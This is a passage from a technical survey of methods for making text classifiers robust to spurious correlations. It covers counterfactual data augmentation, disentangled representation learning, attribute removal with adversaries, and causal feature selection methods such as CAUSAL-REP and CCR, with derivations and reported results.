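The linear classifier did no better than guessing on edited reviews, while BERT lost only five points. The results on texts that no worker had edited are more telling. BERT trained on the mixed set was 85.1% accurate on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. When trained on the same number of original reviews, it reached 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%.

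### Edits that cover too few features

The advantage did not carry over to natural language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares RoBERTa models trained on the 8,300 sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, training on the edited set gave better results than training on the 1,700 original pairs, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

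The model trained on edited data did worse than the one trained only on the original pairs when the test added the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Edited pairs also repeat most of the text they came from. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to collect edits as training data if editing a sentence takes as long as writing a new one, as earlier work had suggested.

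Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the failure. If a premise describes two children eating pizza and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, the model learns from the pair that verbs matter. But "two" appears in both versions with different labels, as "horror" does in the reviews, so the model learns to ignore "two". The model will then miss the contradiction when another hypothesis mentions three children.

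They make this precise with a linear model in which the label y is 1 or −1 and each feature is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label:

robust features: x_r ~ N(y·μ_r, σ_r²)
spurious features: x_s ~ N(y·μ_s, σ_s²)

A complete edit moves all the robust features by −2y·μ_r, to where they would be for the other label, and leaves the spurious features x_s unchanged. The spurious features then have the same average for both labels, so least-squares regression gives them no weight. If the edit moves only some of the robust features, the unedited robust features also have the same average for both labels and get no weight.

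This can be worse than not editing at all. For example, if robust and spurious features have equal strength and unit variance, and the edited features carry a quarter of the robust signal (measured by squared means), the calculated error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 without edits. Error here is the squared difference from the ideal model's predictions on data where the spurious features are uninformative.

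Joshi and He tested the idea on real data by sorting the workers' SNLI edits by type and training RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

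Training on either type of edit in the table improved accuracy on that type and reduced it on most others, although training on insertions also helped with deletions. Training on a broader type, edits that replaced whole phrases, slightly lowered accuracy on that type but raised it on replaced, inserted and deleted words. Mixing more types into a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MultiNLI. Edited data outperformed ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, presumably because larger ordinary samples kept adding new features while the workers kept making the same kinds of edit. Pretraining also mattered, as edited data made little difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%.

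The edits also strengthened the negation shortcut, because negation words predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited set. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

These results are compatible with the gains on reviews. A film review expresses its sentiment in many places, so reversing it takes many edits, while changing one word can reverse the label of an SNLI pair. Two workers who edited the same review made the same changes only about a quarter of the time, which also suggests that the review edits covered many features. But the positive results came from weaker models, and the gap might shrink with RoBERTa.

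### Rewriting a text as if Z had been different

The edits so far change only the label, but an analyst who knows the confounder Z can instead change Z and keep the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) does this for clinical notes, where Z is the caregiver who wrote the note. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style predicts the diagnosis. In the paper's causal graph, the diagnosis and the caregiver both affect the note, and the link between them can change from hospital to hospital.

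Ideally, every one of the K caregivers would write a note about every one of the N patients. Training would then minimise the average loss over all versions, each with the patient's true label:

(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_z ℓ(f(xᵢ(z)), yᵢ)

In this collection, style and diagnosis are unrelated. With unlimited data and perfect rewriting, the loss equals the loss in a population where every caregiver is equally likely to see every kind of patient.

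Reweighting the original notes has the same aim as rewriting them but relies on rare combinations of label and Z. If a two-valued Z matches a balanced label 99% of the time, the weights make 10,000 examples about as informative as 400 equally weighted ones. Rewriting avoids this loss but introduces errors whenever the new notes differ from what the caregiver would have written.

Feder and colleagues give an example of such an error. One caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, while another rarely does. A language model imitating the first caregiver may generate a high reading for a patient who never had one, treating a fact about that caregiver's patients as part of the caregiver's style.

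The remedy is to use other records M, such as vital signs, medications and lab results. The assumption, which statisticians call ignorability, is X(z) ⟂ Z | M. Among patients with the same records, the choice of caregiver must be unrelated to the notes that each caregiver would write. Every caregiver must also see patients with every kind of record. Feder and colleagues then estimate the missing note in one of two ways:

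- In matched prompting, a language model rewrites the note in the style of notes that caregiver z wrote about patients with similar records.
- Difference-in-differences works on vectors. It takes a similar patient j with the same first caregiver, whose discharge summary z wrote, and adds the change between that patient's earlier note and summary to patient i's earlier note: xᵢ(z) = xᵢ,earlier + (xⱼ − xⱼ,earlier).

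The second method assumes that the change would have been the same for both patients. That change includes any change in patient j's health as well as the change of caregiver, so the patients need to be closely matched.

The classifiers were trained on MIMIC-III and tested on notes from other hospitals. For recognising clinical conditions, difference-in-differences raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 over standard training. It also outperformed reweighting, the MMD penalty and IRM. Having a language model write more examples without matched records improved results less than any of these methods.

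A second experiment used 1,755 restaurant reviews, sampled so that mentioning the food was correlated with the rating. A language model rewrote each review as a more or less detailed reviewer might have written it. When the correlation changed, training on the rewrites gave 75% accuracy, compared with 64% for standard training and 68% for reweighting. Asking for more examples without matching lowered accuracy to 62%. When the data did not shift, matched rewriting lowered accuracy by about one point.

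### Edits written by language models

Language models have made edits much cheaper. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes than the minimal ones crowd workers had made, and in some settings the results were better training data for sentiment classification than the human edits. *CoBA* (2025) moves further from minimal editing by breaking a text into subject–relation–object statements, changing some of them and having a language model write a new text from the result. It reports better accuracy both on familiar data and under distribution shift, but finds that texts generated to correct one model may not help another.

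*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) addresses the negation problem in SNLI, where every hypothesis that contains "nobody is" is labelled a contradiction. The method keeps these hypotheses unchanged and uses GPT-5 mini to edit the premise until a different label applies. The same hypothesis then appears with two labels, so no phrase in it can predict the label. Two language models check each edit, and the method discards any on which they disagree.

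Training on edited pairs alone may make a model forget what it learned from the original data, so each pass through the data also includes an equal number of freshly drawn SNLI pairs. Consistency, the share of cases in which the model labels both the original and the edited pair correctly, rose from 63.5% to 81.0% for a small model, ELECTRA-Small. The model's accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by about a point, to 88.4%. The test edits came from the same procedure as the training edits, so this gain, like the one on antonym swaps, could be specific to that kind of edit.

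### What an edit must hold fixed

An edit counts as an intervention on one factor if it changes only that factor and whatever in the text depends on it. An edit that reverses the label should therefore keep the topic, style and source the same, and an edit that changes Z should keep all the evidence about the label.

Minimal edits don't fully meet this standard, because they change less than the writer would have. Someone who disliked a film would probably have described different scenes as well as used different adjectives. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the passages that workers had edited and trained simple classifiers on the rest, and the classifiers still predicted the original sentiment with 58% to 60% accuracy. BERT could also tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time. Signs of editing would predict sentiment if workers edited only negative reviews, but they don't by themselves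 if workers edit equal numbers of reviews in each direction.

Other edits change too much. Removing the food from a restaurant review may also remove the reason for a low rating, and then the old label no longer fits. Keeping the hypothesis fixed can also move a shortcut into the premise. One of Román Jaimes's examples adds "alone" to the premise to turn a neutral pair into a contradiction, and "alone" was among the words Kaushik's workers most often added for that purpose.

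An edit is easiest to check when a program can recognise the feature being edited. Ravuru and Srivastava use edits to check which shortcuts a classifier relies on, and they define each shortcut as an expression that is true or false for any text. A program can then confirm that an edit has removed the shortcut, but not that the rest of the meaning is unchanged.

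## Learning disentangled latent factors from text

Rewriting a review can change its sentiment while leaving its genre unchanged. An encoder could separate the two without any rewriting by storing sentiment in one part of its vector and genre in another. In a disentangled representation, each part of the vector carries one underlying factor.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the usual assumption that a few random hidden factors together produce the observed data. For a film review, the factors might be the genre and how much the reviewer liked the film. In a disentangled representation, changing one factor changes one part of the vector. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition.

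If s, the sentiment part, depends on genre only through the star rating, a classifier that uses only s meets the condition that Veitch and colleagues derived for star ratings. Its predictions then stay valid when horror films start to get better ratings, as long as the overall share of good ratings doesn't change.

The same information arranged differently doesn't offer this protection. If g stands for genre and the two coordinates are s + g and s − g, both change with genre, so dropping one leaves genre in the other. A classifier could add the two to recover s, but if genre predicts the rating in the training data, a classifier trained in the standard way will use g as well.

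### Training objectives

A variational autoencoder (VAE) tries to find the factors without labels. Its encoder turns each text into a mean and a variance for every coordinate and draws a vector z from that distribution, and a decoder rebuilds the text from z. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution for a text, q(z | x), lies from a fixed prior p(z), which usually consists of independent standard normal coordinates. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE uses a larger value to press harder towards independence. For a coordinate with mean μ and variance σ², the KL cost is

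½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL penalty on a coordinate is zero when μ is 0 and σ² is 1 for every text, so that the coordinate carries no information. Training therefore makes a coordinate informative only if doing so improves reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty. Other versions, such as FactorVAE, penalise dependence between the coordinates directly.

A decoder that predicts each word from the previous ones can write plausible sentences without using the latent vector z, so training can produce a z that encodes nothing about the text. This problem mostly doesn't arise with images. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, observed it in an ordinary VAE, whose average KL term fell to 0.02. They avoided it in the β-VAE by setting β between 0.2 and 0.8. Researchers working with text may therefore have to weaken the penalty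 that is supposed to separate the factors.

Labels let a developer decide in advance what each part of the vector should contain. *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (John, Bahuleyan and Mou, 2018) divides the vector into a style block s, where the style is sentiment, and a content block c. Each block is trained so that one classifier succeeds on it and a second classifier, called an adversary, fails.

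| Block | Its classifier predicts | Its adversary tries to predict |
|---|---|---|
| s | The sentiment label | The content words in the sentence |
| c | The content words in the sentence | The sentiment label |

The content words exclude function words such as "the" and everything in a published list of sentiment words. The total loss for the encoder is

J = J_rebuild + λ₁ · J_label(s) + λ₂ · J_words(c) − λ₃ · H(label | c) − λ₄ · H(words | s)

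The first three terms are the losses for rebuilding the sentence and for the two classifiers. H is the entropy of an adversary's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With two labels, H is 0.69 when the adversary gives each a probability of 50%, and 0.33 when it gives one 90%. For each batch, training first updates the adversaries with the encoder fixed, then updates the encoder, decoder and classifiers with the adversaries fixed.

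John and colleagues built this system to rewrite sentences. To turn a complaint into praise, they combine its content block with the average style block of positive reviews. They report better rewrites than earlier systems, but better rewrites don't show whether a classifier that uses s would stay accurate if the data changed. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* describes several related uses of adversaries, all to control generated text. To keep a classifier from relying on genre, a developer would instead need an adversary trained to predict genre from s, which requires a genre label for each review.

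A third objective replaces the adversary with a penalty on mutual information, which measures how much one vector reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. Nobody can compute it exactly for vectors from a neural network. Qian, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Biased Representations*, estimate it with a network T that scores pairs of vectors:

I(z_s, z_t) ≈ average of T over true pairs − log(average of e^T over all pairs)

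Here z_s should carry sensitive attributes such as gender, and z_t the information needed for the task. A true pair comes from a single text, while the second average also includes pairs of vectors from different texts. If the vectors are unrelated, T cannot distinguish the true pairs from the others, and the estimate stays near zero. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times the estimate.

With unlimited data, this estimate equals the true mutual information only for the best possible T and is lower for any other T. A weak T can therefore make two related vectors look independent. In 2021, Colombo and colleagues proposed minimising an upper bound instead, which removes this risk. The personality classifier by Zhu and colleagues uses a penalty to make two vectors orthogonal, which is a much weaker condition than independence. For example, if y is the label, the vectors (y, 0) and (0,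 y) are orthogonal, but both contain the whole label.

### Information that adversaries miss

An adversary's failure to predict an attribute from a representation does not prove that the attribute has been removed. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg used adversarial training to remove writers' demographic attributes from representations of their texts. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations predicted the attributes with substantially higher accuracy.

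One possible reason is that John and colleagues' adversary, a single linear layer, is too simple. Suppose that one coordinate of c is 0 for every negative review, 2 for half of the positive reviews and −2 for the other half. If both labels are equally common, the best linear adversary gives every review a 50% probability of being positive, because any weight on this coordinate that raises the probability for half of the positive reviews lowers it for the other half. The entropy of its predictions is then at the maximum, so the loss is the same as if c contained no information about sentiment, even though a classifier with one hidden layer could predict the sentiment perfectly.

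The adversary also has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing, whereas a classifier trained afterwards learns from a fixed one. At each point in training, the encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights, and it can change again once the adversary adapts.

To check whether an encoder's output still contains information about an attribute, a developer can freeze the encoder and train several new classifiers, including non-linear ones, to predict the attribute from that output. If any of them succeeds, this proves that the information is still there, though not that the main classifier uses it. If they all fail, that is weaker evidence that the information is gone, since a better classifier might have succeeded. Linear erasure, a later alternative, gives an exact guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the attribute, but a non-linear one still might.

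### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the factors

Without labels, there is a more basic obstacle than weak adversaries. Suppose that each review depends on two independent factors with standard normal distributions: a, how much the reviewer liked the film, and b, how frightening the film is. Now rotate them by 45 degrees (and flip one axis):

u = (a + b) / √2
v = (a − b) / √2

The new factors u and v are also standard normal, and their covariance is (Var(a) − Var(b)) / 2 = 0, so they are independent. A decoder that receives u and v can compute a = (u + v) / √2 and b = (u − v) / √2, so it can write the same reviews as a decoder that receives a and b.

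The two models therefore assign the same probability to any collection of reviews, so an objective that measures only fit to the texts and independence of the factors cannot distinguish them. But u mixes the two meanings. A popular film that isn't frightening (a = 1, b = −1) and a frightening film that nobody liked (a = −1, b = 1) both have u = 0.

Locatello and colleagues prove this for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are always infinitely many ways to mix all the factors together without changing their joint distribution. The normal distribution's symmetry makes the example easy but isn't essential. Uniform factors, for instance, can each be transformed into a normal one, rotated, and transformed back. More data doesn't help either, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasises, because the models produce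 the same distribution.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that leads a method to the right factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six VAE methods, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per strength. How well a model separated the factors depended more on the random seed and the settings than on the method. Some models separated the factors well, but identifying those models required labels for the factors. Better separation also did not reduce the number of labelled examples that later classifiers needed.

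The study also found that most of the penalties made the coordinates of the randomly drawn vector less correlated, as intended. But the coordinates of the encoder's mean generally became more correlated as the penalty grew, which is a practical problem because researchers usually pass the mean to a classifier instead of a random draw.

### What extra information restores

A few labels are enough to choose among the rotations in the example. If some reviews have a recorded value of a, the developer can look for the direction in the vector that varies with a. Only rotations that give a its own coordinate have one coordinate that tracks a perfectly and another that is unrelated to it.

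Pairs of texts can replace the labels. If two reviews differ only in a, by Δ, then one of the original factors changes by Δ and the other stays the same, while both rotated factors change by Δ/√2. Requiring that only one coordinate change therefore excludes the rotation, and nobody has to say which factor changed. Reviews that crowd workers edited to reverse the sentiment could serve as such pairs, to the extent that the edits left everything else unchanged.

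Several environments can also help if the factors stay independent in each but their spread changes. If films on a second website vary more in how frightening they are, so that Var(b) is 4 instead of 1, the covariance of u and v there is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. So u and v are independent only on the first site, while a and b are independent on both. A second site with the same spread as the first would not help.

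Some recent methods draw on a model's general knowledge. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) motivate this with a dataset in which every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. The images and numerical labels would be the same if the task were to classify backgrounds, so choosing which features to keep requires knowing that the labels refer to birds. Liu and colleagues therefore split a β-VAE's coordinates using a vision-language model that highlights the parts of an image matching the word "bird". Their experiments are on images, but the argument also applies to reviews in which every horror film has a bad rating.

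### When the factors are correlated

In the rotation example, the right and wrong factors tie. A spurious correlation breaks the tie in favour of the wrong ones. Let a and b each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, as they might if the reviewers in a dataset love frightening films. The pair a and b is no longer independent, so an independence penalty counts against it. But a + b and a − b still have a covariance of zero, and after rescaling they are independent standard normal factors:

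u = (a + b) / √3.6
v = (a − b) / √0.4

They satisfy the penalty perfectly, but a classifier that uses only u becomes less reliable if the correlation between opinion and frightfulness changes after training. The correlation between u and the reviewer's opinion a falls from 0.95 in training to 0.71 if opinion and frightfulness become unrelated, and to 0.32 if their correlation reverses to −0.8.

Some independent pairs are less harmful. Opinion a and the remainder b − 0.8a are also independent, and a classifier that used only the first would be safe. However, the independence penalty does not favor this pair over u and v.

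Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that if the true factors are correlated and the model's prior makes its own factors independent, a model that fits the data distribution perfectly must mix the true factors. They illustrate this with foot length and height. A model with a separate, independent coordinate for each would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who are very rare in the data, so it would fit the data less well than a model with a coordinate for overall size.

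They then trained 4,260 models on artificial images in which they had correlated two factors. In one dataset, these were an object's size and the viewing angle. One coordinate typically followed the main line of the correlation, and another captured deviations from it, as u and v do. The table gives their entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate.

| Correlation of size and angle | Size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
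|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller on the other two image collections, where the strongest correlation raised the score to 0.17 and 0.20, compared with medians of 0.13 and 0.16. Standard measures of disentanglement, which average over all the factors, did not reveal the problem.

Two repairs worked. In the first, Träuble and colleagues took a finished model, labelled the size and angle in 100 images, and used linear regression to replace the two mixed coordinates with predictions of the labelled factors. This reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. Linear regression sometimes failed for factors with no natural order, such as colour. The second repair was to train on pairs of images that differ in one factor, without specifying which one. Models trained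 this way often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs themselves followed the correlation.

Sentiment labels alone would not be enough in the two-block design. Suppose sentiment and genre are each evenly split and match in 80% of the training reviews. If s identifies the sentiment and c the genre, the two blocks must share at least 0.19 nats of mutual information, because sentiment and genre do. A penalty can fall below that level only if a block loses some of the information it is supposed to carry. An adversary that compares only reviews with the same rating would avoid this conflict, for the same reason that the conditional penalty suits star ratings better than the marginal one.

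Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, drop the requirement that factors be independent and require only that every combination of their values be possible, however rare. If a and b can take any values from −1 to 1 in any combination, knowing a does not rule out any value of b, even when the two are strongly correlated. Mixtures such as a + b and a − b lack this property. When a + b is 2, both a and b must be 1, so a − b must be 0, but when a + b is 0, a − b can be anything from −2 to 2.

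Their score measures how far a representation is from allowing every combination of factor values. They tested it on pairs of representations from four image datasets whose factors had correlations above 0.8. In each pair, one representation had the true factors and the other had mixtures of them. The score identified the true factors in 89% to almost 100% of the pairs. Total correlation, the usual measure of dependence, did so in 86% of the pairs on one dataset but in only 7% to 16% on the other three, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually rated the mixtures as more independent than the true factors. The new score is still vulnerable to the overlap problem. If no horror film in the data has a good rating, the true factors fail the test.

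### Tests on text

Researchers can measure disentanglement properly only if they know the true factors, which is rare for text. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated two corpora with known factors. One has 720,000 sentences like "in 1995, Anna was a nurse in Paris", built from ten years, 40 names, 20 occupations, 30 cities and three templates. The other has grammatical but often meaningless sentences, and its factors are the words chosen for each part of speech. The first corpus is the easy case for disentanglement because its factors are independent.

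Still, no VAE method was clearly best. Scores varied much more between runs with different random starts than between methods. A method that encourages most coordinates to be near zero did best on the first corpus but worse than a plain autoencoder on the second. The measures are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues built a perfect representation by hand, with one coordinate per factor, and its scores on six published measures ranged from 5 to 100 out of 100.

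In another test, the texts were sequences of four symbols, each an independent factor. Zhang and colleagues changed the vectors from their two best-scoring models one coordinate at a time and decoded the results. Only the first symbol changed with one model, and only the first two with the other. A high score therefore didn't mean that each factor had its own coordinate.

They also used the encoders for ordinary topic classification, and the method with sparse vectors was the most accurate on both datasets. They note that this could be due to sparsity rather than disentanglement. The test data also came from the same distribution as the training data. In 2021, Vishnubhotla, Hirst and Rudzicz compared objectives for separating style and content and concluded that the models still needed considerable supervision to perform well.

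Qian and colleagues get this supervision from prompts. For each text, they ask a language model for one-word answers to two questions. The first asks whether the text contains information about race, gender, religion or similar attributes. The second asks for the core aspect of hatred or of the writer's feelings, depending on the task. They use the model's internal vector at the position where each answer would begin, rather than the answer itself. This gives z_s for the first question and z_t for the second. A small classifier then learns to predict the label, and its training includes the mutual-information penalty between the two vectors.

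They tested this with six models of up to 3 billion parameters, on tweets labelled for offensive language and for sentiment. Compared with an unsplit representation, the full method changed F1 by −0.4 to +4.1 points, with an average gain of 1.5. Most of the average gain came from the task question. Adding the penalty to z_t improved F1 by only 0.4 points on average.

The separation was also far from complete. The table shows F1 for classifiers that used only one of the vectors.

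| Model | Offensive language, z_s | Offensive language, z_t | Sentiment, z_s | Sentiment, z_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.8 | 89.3 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| GPT-2-small | 90.9 | 90.7 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 91.1 | 91.7 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.0 | 88.0 | 64.2 | 76.4 |

In every model except Qwen, the vector meant for race, gender and religion predicts both labels almost as well as the vector meant for the task. For offensive language this may be unavoidable, since insults often refer to such attributes. But two vectors that both predict the label so well must be statistically dependent. Qian and colleagues report very low values on a standard measure of dependence, at most 0.0001, but these values don't prove that the vectors are independent.

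Their robustness test swaps words such as "he" and "she" or "Christian" and "Muslim" and measures the change in F1. With the original representations, F1 changed by at most 0.9 points and usually less than 0.4, so there was little for the method to improve. The test can also understate how much predictions change, because tweets without any such words stayed in the test set unchanged and flips in opposite directions can cancel out in F1. A harder test would change the share of tweets mentioning a group that are offensive. *BATED* (2025), another disentanglement method for social bias, reports better overall fairness and task performance than earlier methods across seven pretrained language models.

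### CAUSAL-REP

Wang and Jordan also propose CAUSAL-REP, a method that needs neither a recorded confounder nor several environments. It scores each coordinate of a representation by the probability that the coordinate is both necessary and sufficient for the label. Cheng and colleagues estimate the same probability for single words.

Its causal graph treats the words as causes of the label, because annotators read a text before they label it. An unobserved common cause C makes certain words occur together. If "spaceship" and "thrilling" tend to appear in the same reviews, "spaceship" will predict a positive label even if only "thrilling" affects it. To isolate the effect of a coordinate f_j, the method holds C and the other coordinates fixed:

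score of f_j = average over C of [P(y | f_j = its value, rest, C) − P(y | f_j ≠ its value, rest, C)]

This is backdoor adjustment with C as the confounder. The score is a lower bound on the probability of necessity and sufficiency, and equals it under monotonicity.

For text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a factor model, a relative of principal component analysis, to the word counts, and use it to estimate C for each text.
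2. Predict the label from the representation and the estimated C together.
3. Adjust the representation to raise the scores of its coordinates, and repeat step 2 as it changes.
4. Train the final classifier on the representation alone, without C.

The words must determine C almost exactly so that the method can hold it fixed, but the representation must still vary when C is fixed, because otherwise the method cannot estimate an effect. These requirements conflict, so CAUSAL-REP penalises coordinates that C predicts well and favours representations that depend on few words. If a spurious feature and a genuine one always occur together, the method excludes both.

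In the main test on text, Wang and Jordan added the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" at random to positive training reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp, so that the words had a correlation of about 0.9 with the label. Logistic regression gave these words the most weight, and its accuracy dropped on test reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP relied on words more related to the rating, and its accuracy was about the same with and without the added words.

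The test suits the method well because the four words all depend on the label and therefore occur together. The factor model can capture them in C, and they then add little to the prediction. The model might miss a spurious word that doesn't occur with others. Genuine words of praise also tend to occur together, so the method could discard some of them too. The graph doesn't quite fit the data, because the labels were star ratings from the reviewers themselves.

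Results on the film and Kindle reviews that Wang and Culotta had used suggest that this drawback occurs in practice. The table compares accuracy on ordinary reviews and on counterfactual ones with the sentiment reversed.

| Dataset | Ordinary, logistic regression | Ordinary, CAUSAL-REP | Counterfactual, logistic regression | Counterfactual, CAUSAL-REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
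| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

CAUSAL-REP's accuracy changes much less between the two kinds of review, which Wang and Jordan take as a sign that it avoids spurious features. On Kindle reviews, however, it gains 10 points on the counterfactual set and loses 23 on the ordinary one. Wang and Culotta's automatically generated reviews brought a similar gain with a much smaller loss, though their method also used a list of antonyms.

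## Selecting and erasing features in a trained encoder

Separating a text's factors while an encoder is still learning is hard, and it may not be necessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that standard training gives the encoder usable representations of the relevant features, even when the final layer relies on spurious ones. They retrain only the final layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group. If a review's vector encodes both sentiment and genre, the new layer can give sentiment more weight and genre less.

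Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that this repair can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. The repair also requires group labels, which developers often lack. Other methods score the vector's coordinates to decide which to use, or delete one chosen attribute from the vector.

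### Masking one coordinate at a time

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, score the coordinates. Their Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) needs no group labels and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT so that its final vector has 128 or 150 coordinates, with a penalty on the covariance between different coordinates.
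2. Freeze everything except the final layer.
3. For each training text, set one coordinate at a time to zero and measure how far the probability of the correct label falls.
4. Retrain the final layer with a loss that rewards large falls and gives extra weight to examples that seem to belong to small groups.

Step 3 estimates the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which Cheng and colleagues applied to words. For a coordinate, it is the probability that the model would predict the correct label y with the coordinate in place and a different label without it. The two separate probabilities don't determine this joint one, but they do limit it. For any two events, P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1, because P(A or B) cannot exceed 1. Let A be "y with the coordinate" and B "not y without it". Then

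PNS ≥ P(y with it) + P(not y without it) − 1 = P(y with it) − P(y without it)

If the difference is negative, the bound is zero.

The published formula subtracts P(not y without the coordinate), but the derivation gives P(y without the coordinate). If the correct label has a probability of 90% with or without a coordinate, the bound should be 0, but the published formula gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If removing a coordinate cuts the probability from 90% to 20%, the bound should be 0.7, but the published formula gives 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Training on the published formula would reward useless coordinates, so the inequality sign in the subtracted term is presumably a misprint, although Zhou and Zhu repeat it when they explain how to estimate that term.

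With h coordinates, the final layer minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ (1/p̂ᵢ) · [loss(xᵢ, yᵢ) − (λ/h) Σⱼ log PNSⱼ]

where PNSⱼ stands for the lower bound and p̂ᵢ sets the example's weight. The logarithm has an odd effect for a method meant to select features. Two coordinates with scores of 0.6 and 0.01 contribute −5.1 to the sum of logs, while two with scores of 0.3 contribute −2.4. The reward therefore favours a classifier in which every coordinate matters somewhat over one that relies on a few good ones.

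### Inverse propensity weighting

The weights in step 4 come from a standard technique in causal inference. If a study reaches only one in ten members of some group, the researcher can count each of them ten times. Here the propensity is P(z | y), the share of examples with label y that have the spurious feature z. With K possible values of z, the weight is

w(y, z) = 1 / (K · P(z | y))

In the MultiNLI training set, 2.2% of the entailed hypotheses contain a negation word. Each of these gets a weight of 22.6, and each of the others gets 0.51. The two groups then contribute equally to the loss for their label, so negation no longer predicts entailment. Makar and colleagues use the weights P(z) / P(z | y), where y is the label and z is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Their weights differ from these only in preserving the overall frequency of z.

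CCR has no labels for z, so it treats the training examples that the first-stage model misclassifies as the small groups and uses their share of the data as the propensity. This only works if the model makes mistakes on its training data. A model that fits that data as closely as Sagawa and colleagues' BERT did would leave almost no errors to reweight. Some examples will also be misclassified simply because they are difficult or mislabelled.

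### Results on restyled reviews

To see what each component adds, Zhou and Zhu used Yelp reviews that a previous study had rewritten in the style of Hemingway or Shakespeare. The task is to tell two-star from four-star reviews. In the 1,810 training reviews, most of the negative ones imitate Hemingway and most of the positive ones imitate Shakespeare.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.0% |
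| Reweighting only | 85.7% |
| Masking reward only | 85.8% |
| Decorrelation only | 86.6% |
| Decorrelation and reweighting | 87.0% |
| Decorrelation and masking reward | 87.0% |
| All three | 88.7% |

Decorrelation alone achieves almost half of the total gain. This is surprising because style and rating are correlated at about 0.49 in the training data, so uncorrelated coordinates cannot fully separate them. Zhou and Zhu suggest that decorrelation gives the other two components a more effective representation to work with.

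The differences are small for an experiment run with a single random seed. The accuracies are consistent with a worst group of about 230 test reviews, in which case the full method classified only about five more reviews correctly than decorrelation alone. How the propensities were estimated didn't matter much either. With weights from AFR, an earlier method that emphasises examples on which the first model did poorly, the score was 89.2%.

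### What masking reveals

Zhou and Zhu call a coordinate with a high PNS a causal feature. But setting a coordinate to zero is an intervention on the classifier, so it shows what the classifier uses rather than what led a reviewer to give two stars or four.

Suppose one coordinate records whether a review sounds like Shakespeare. For a four-star review in that style, the model gives the correct label a probability of 90% with the coordinate and 60% without it. The coordinate therefore scores 0.3, although the style did not affect the reviewer's opinion of the restaurant. Only reviews whose style is misleading count against the coordinate, such as a two-star review in Shakespeare's style, where it lowers the probability of the correct label and scores zero.

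In the training data, 74% of reviews have the style that usually goes with their rating, so the style coordinate usually helps predict the rating. Reweighting can balance these reviews against those whose style doesn't match their rating. The evidence that style is spurious therefore comes from the weights, which are based on a guess about what the first model's mistakes have in common.

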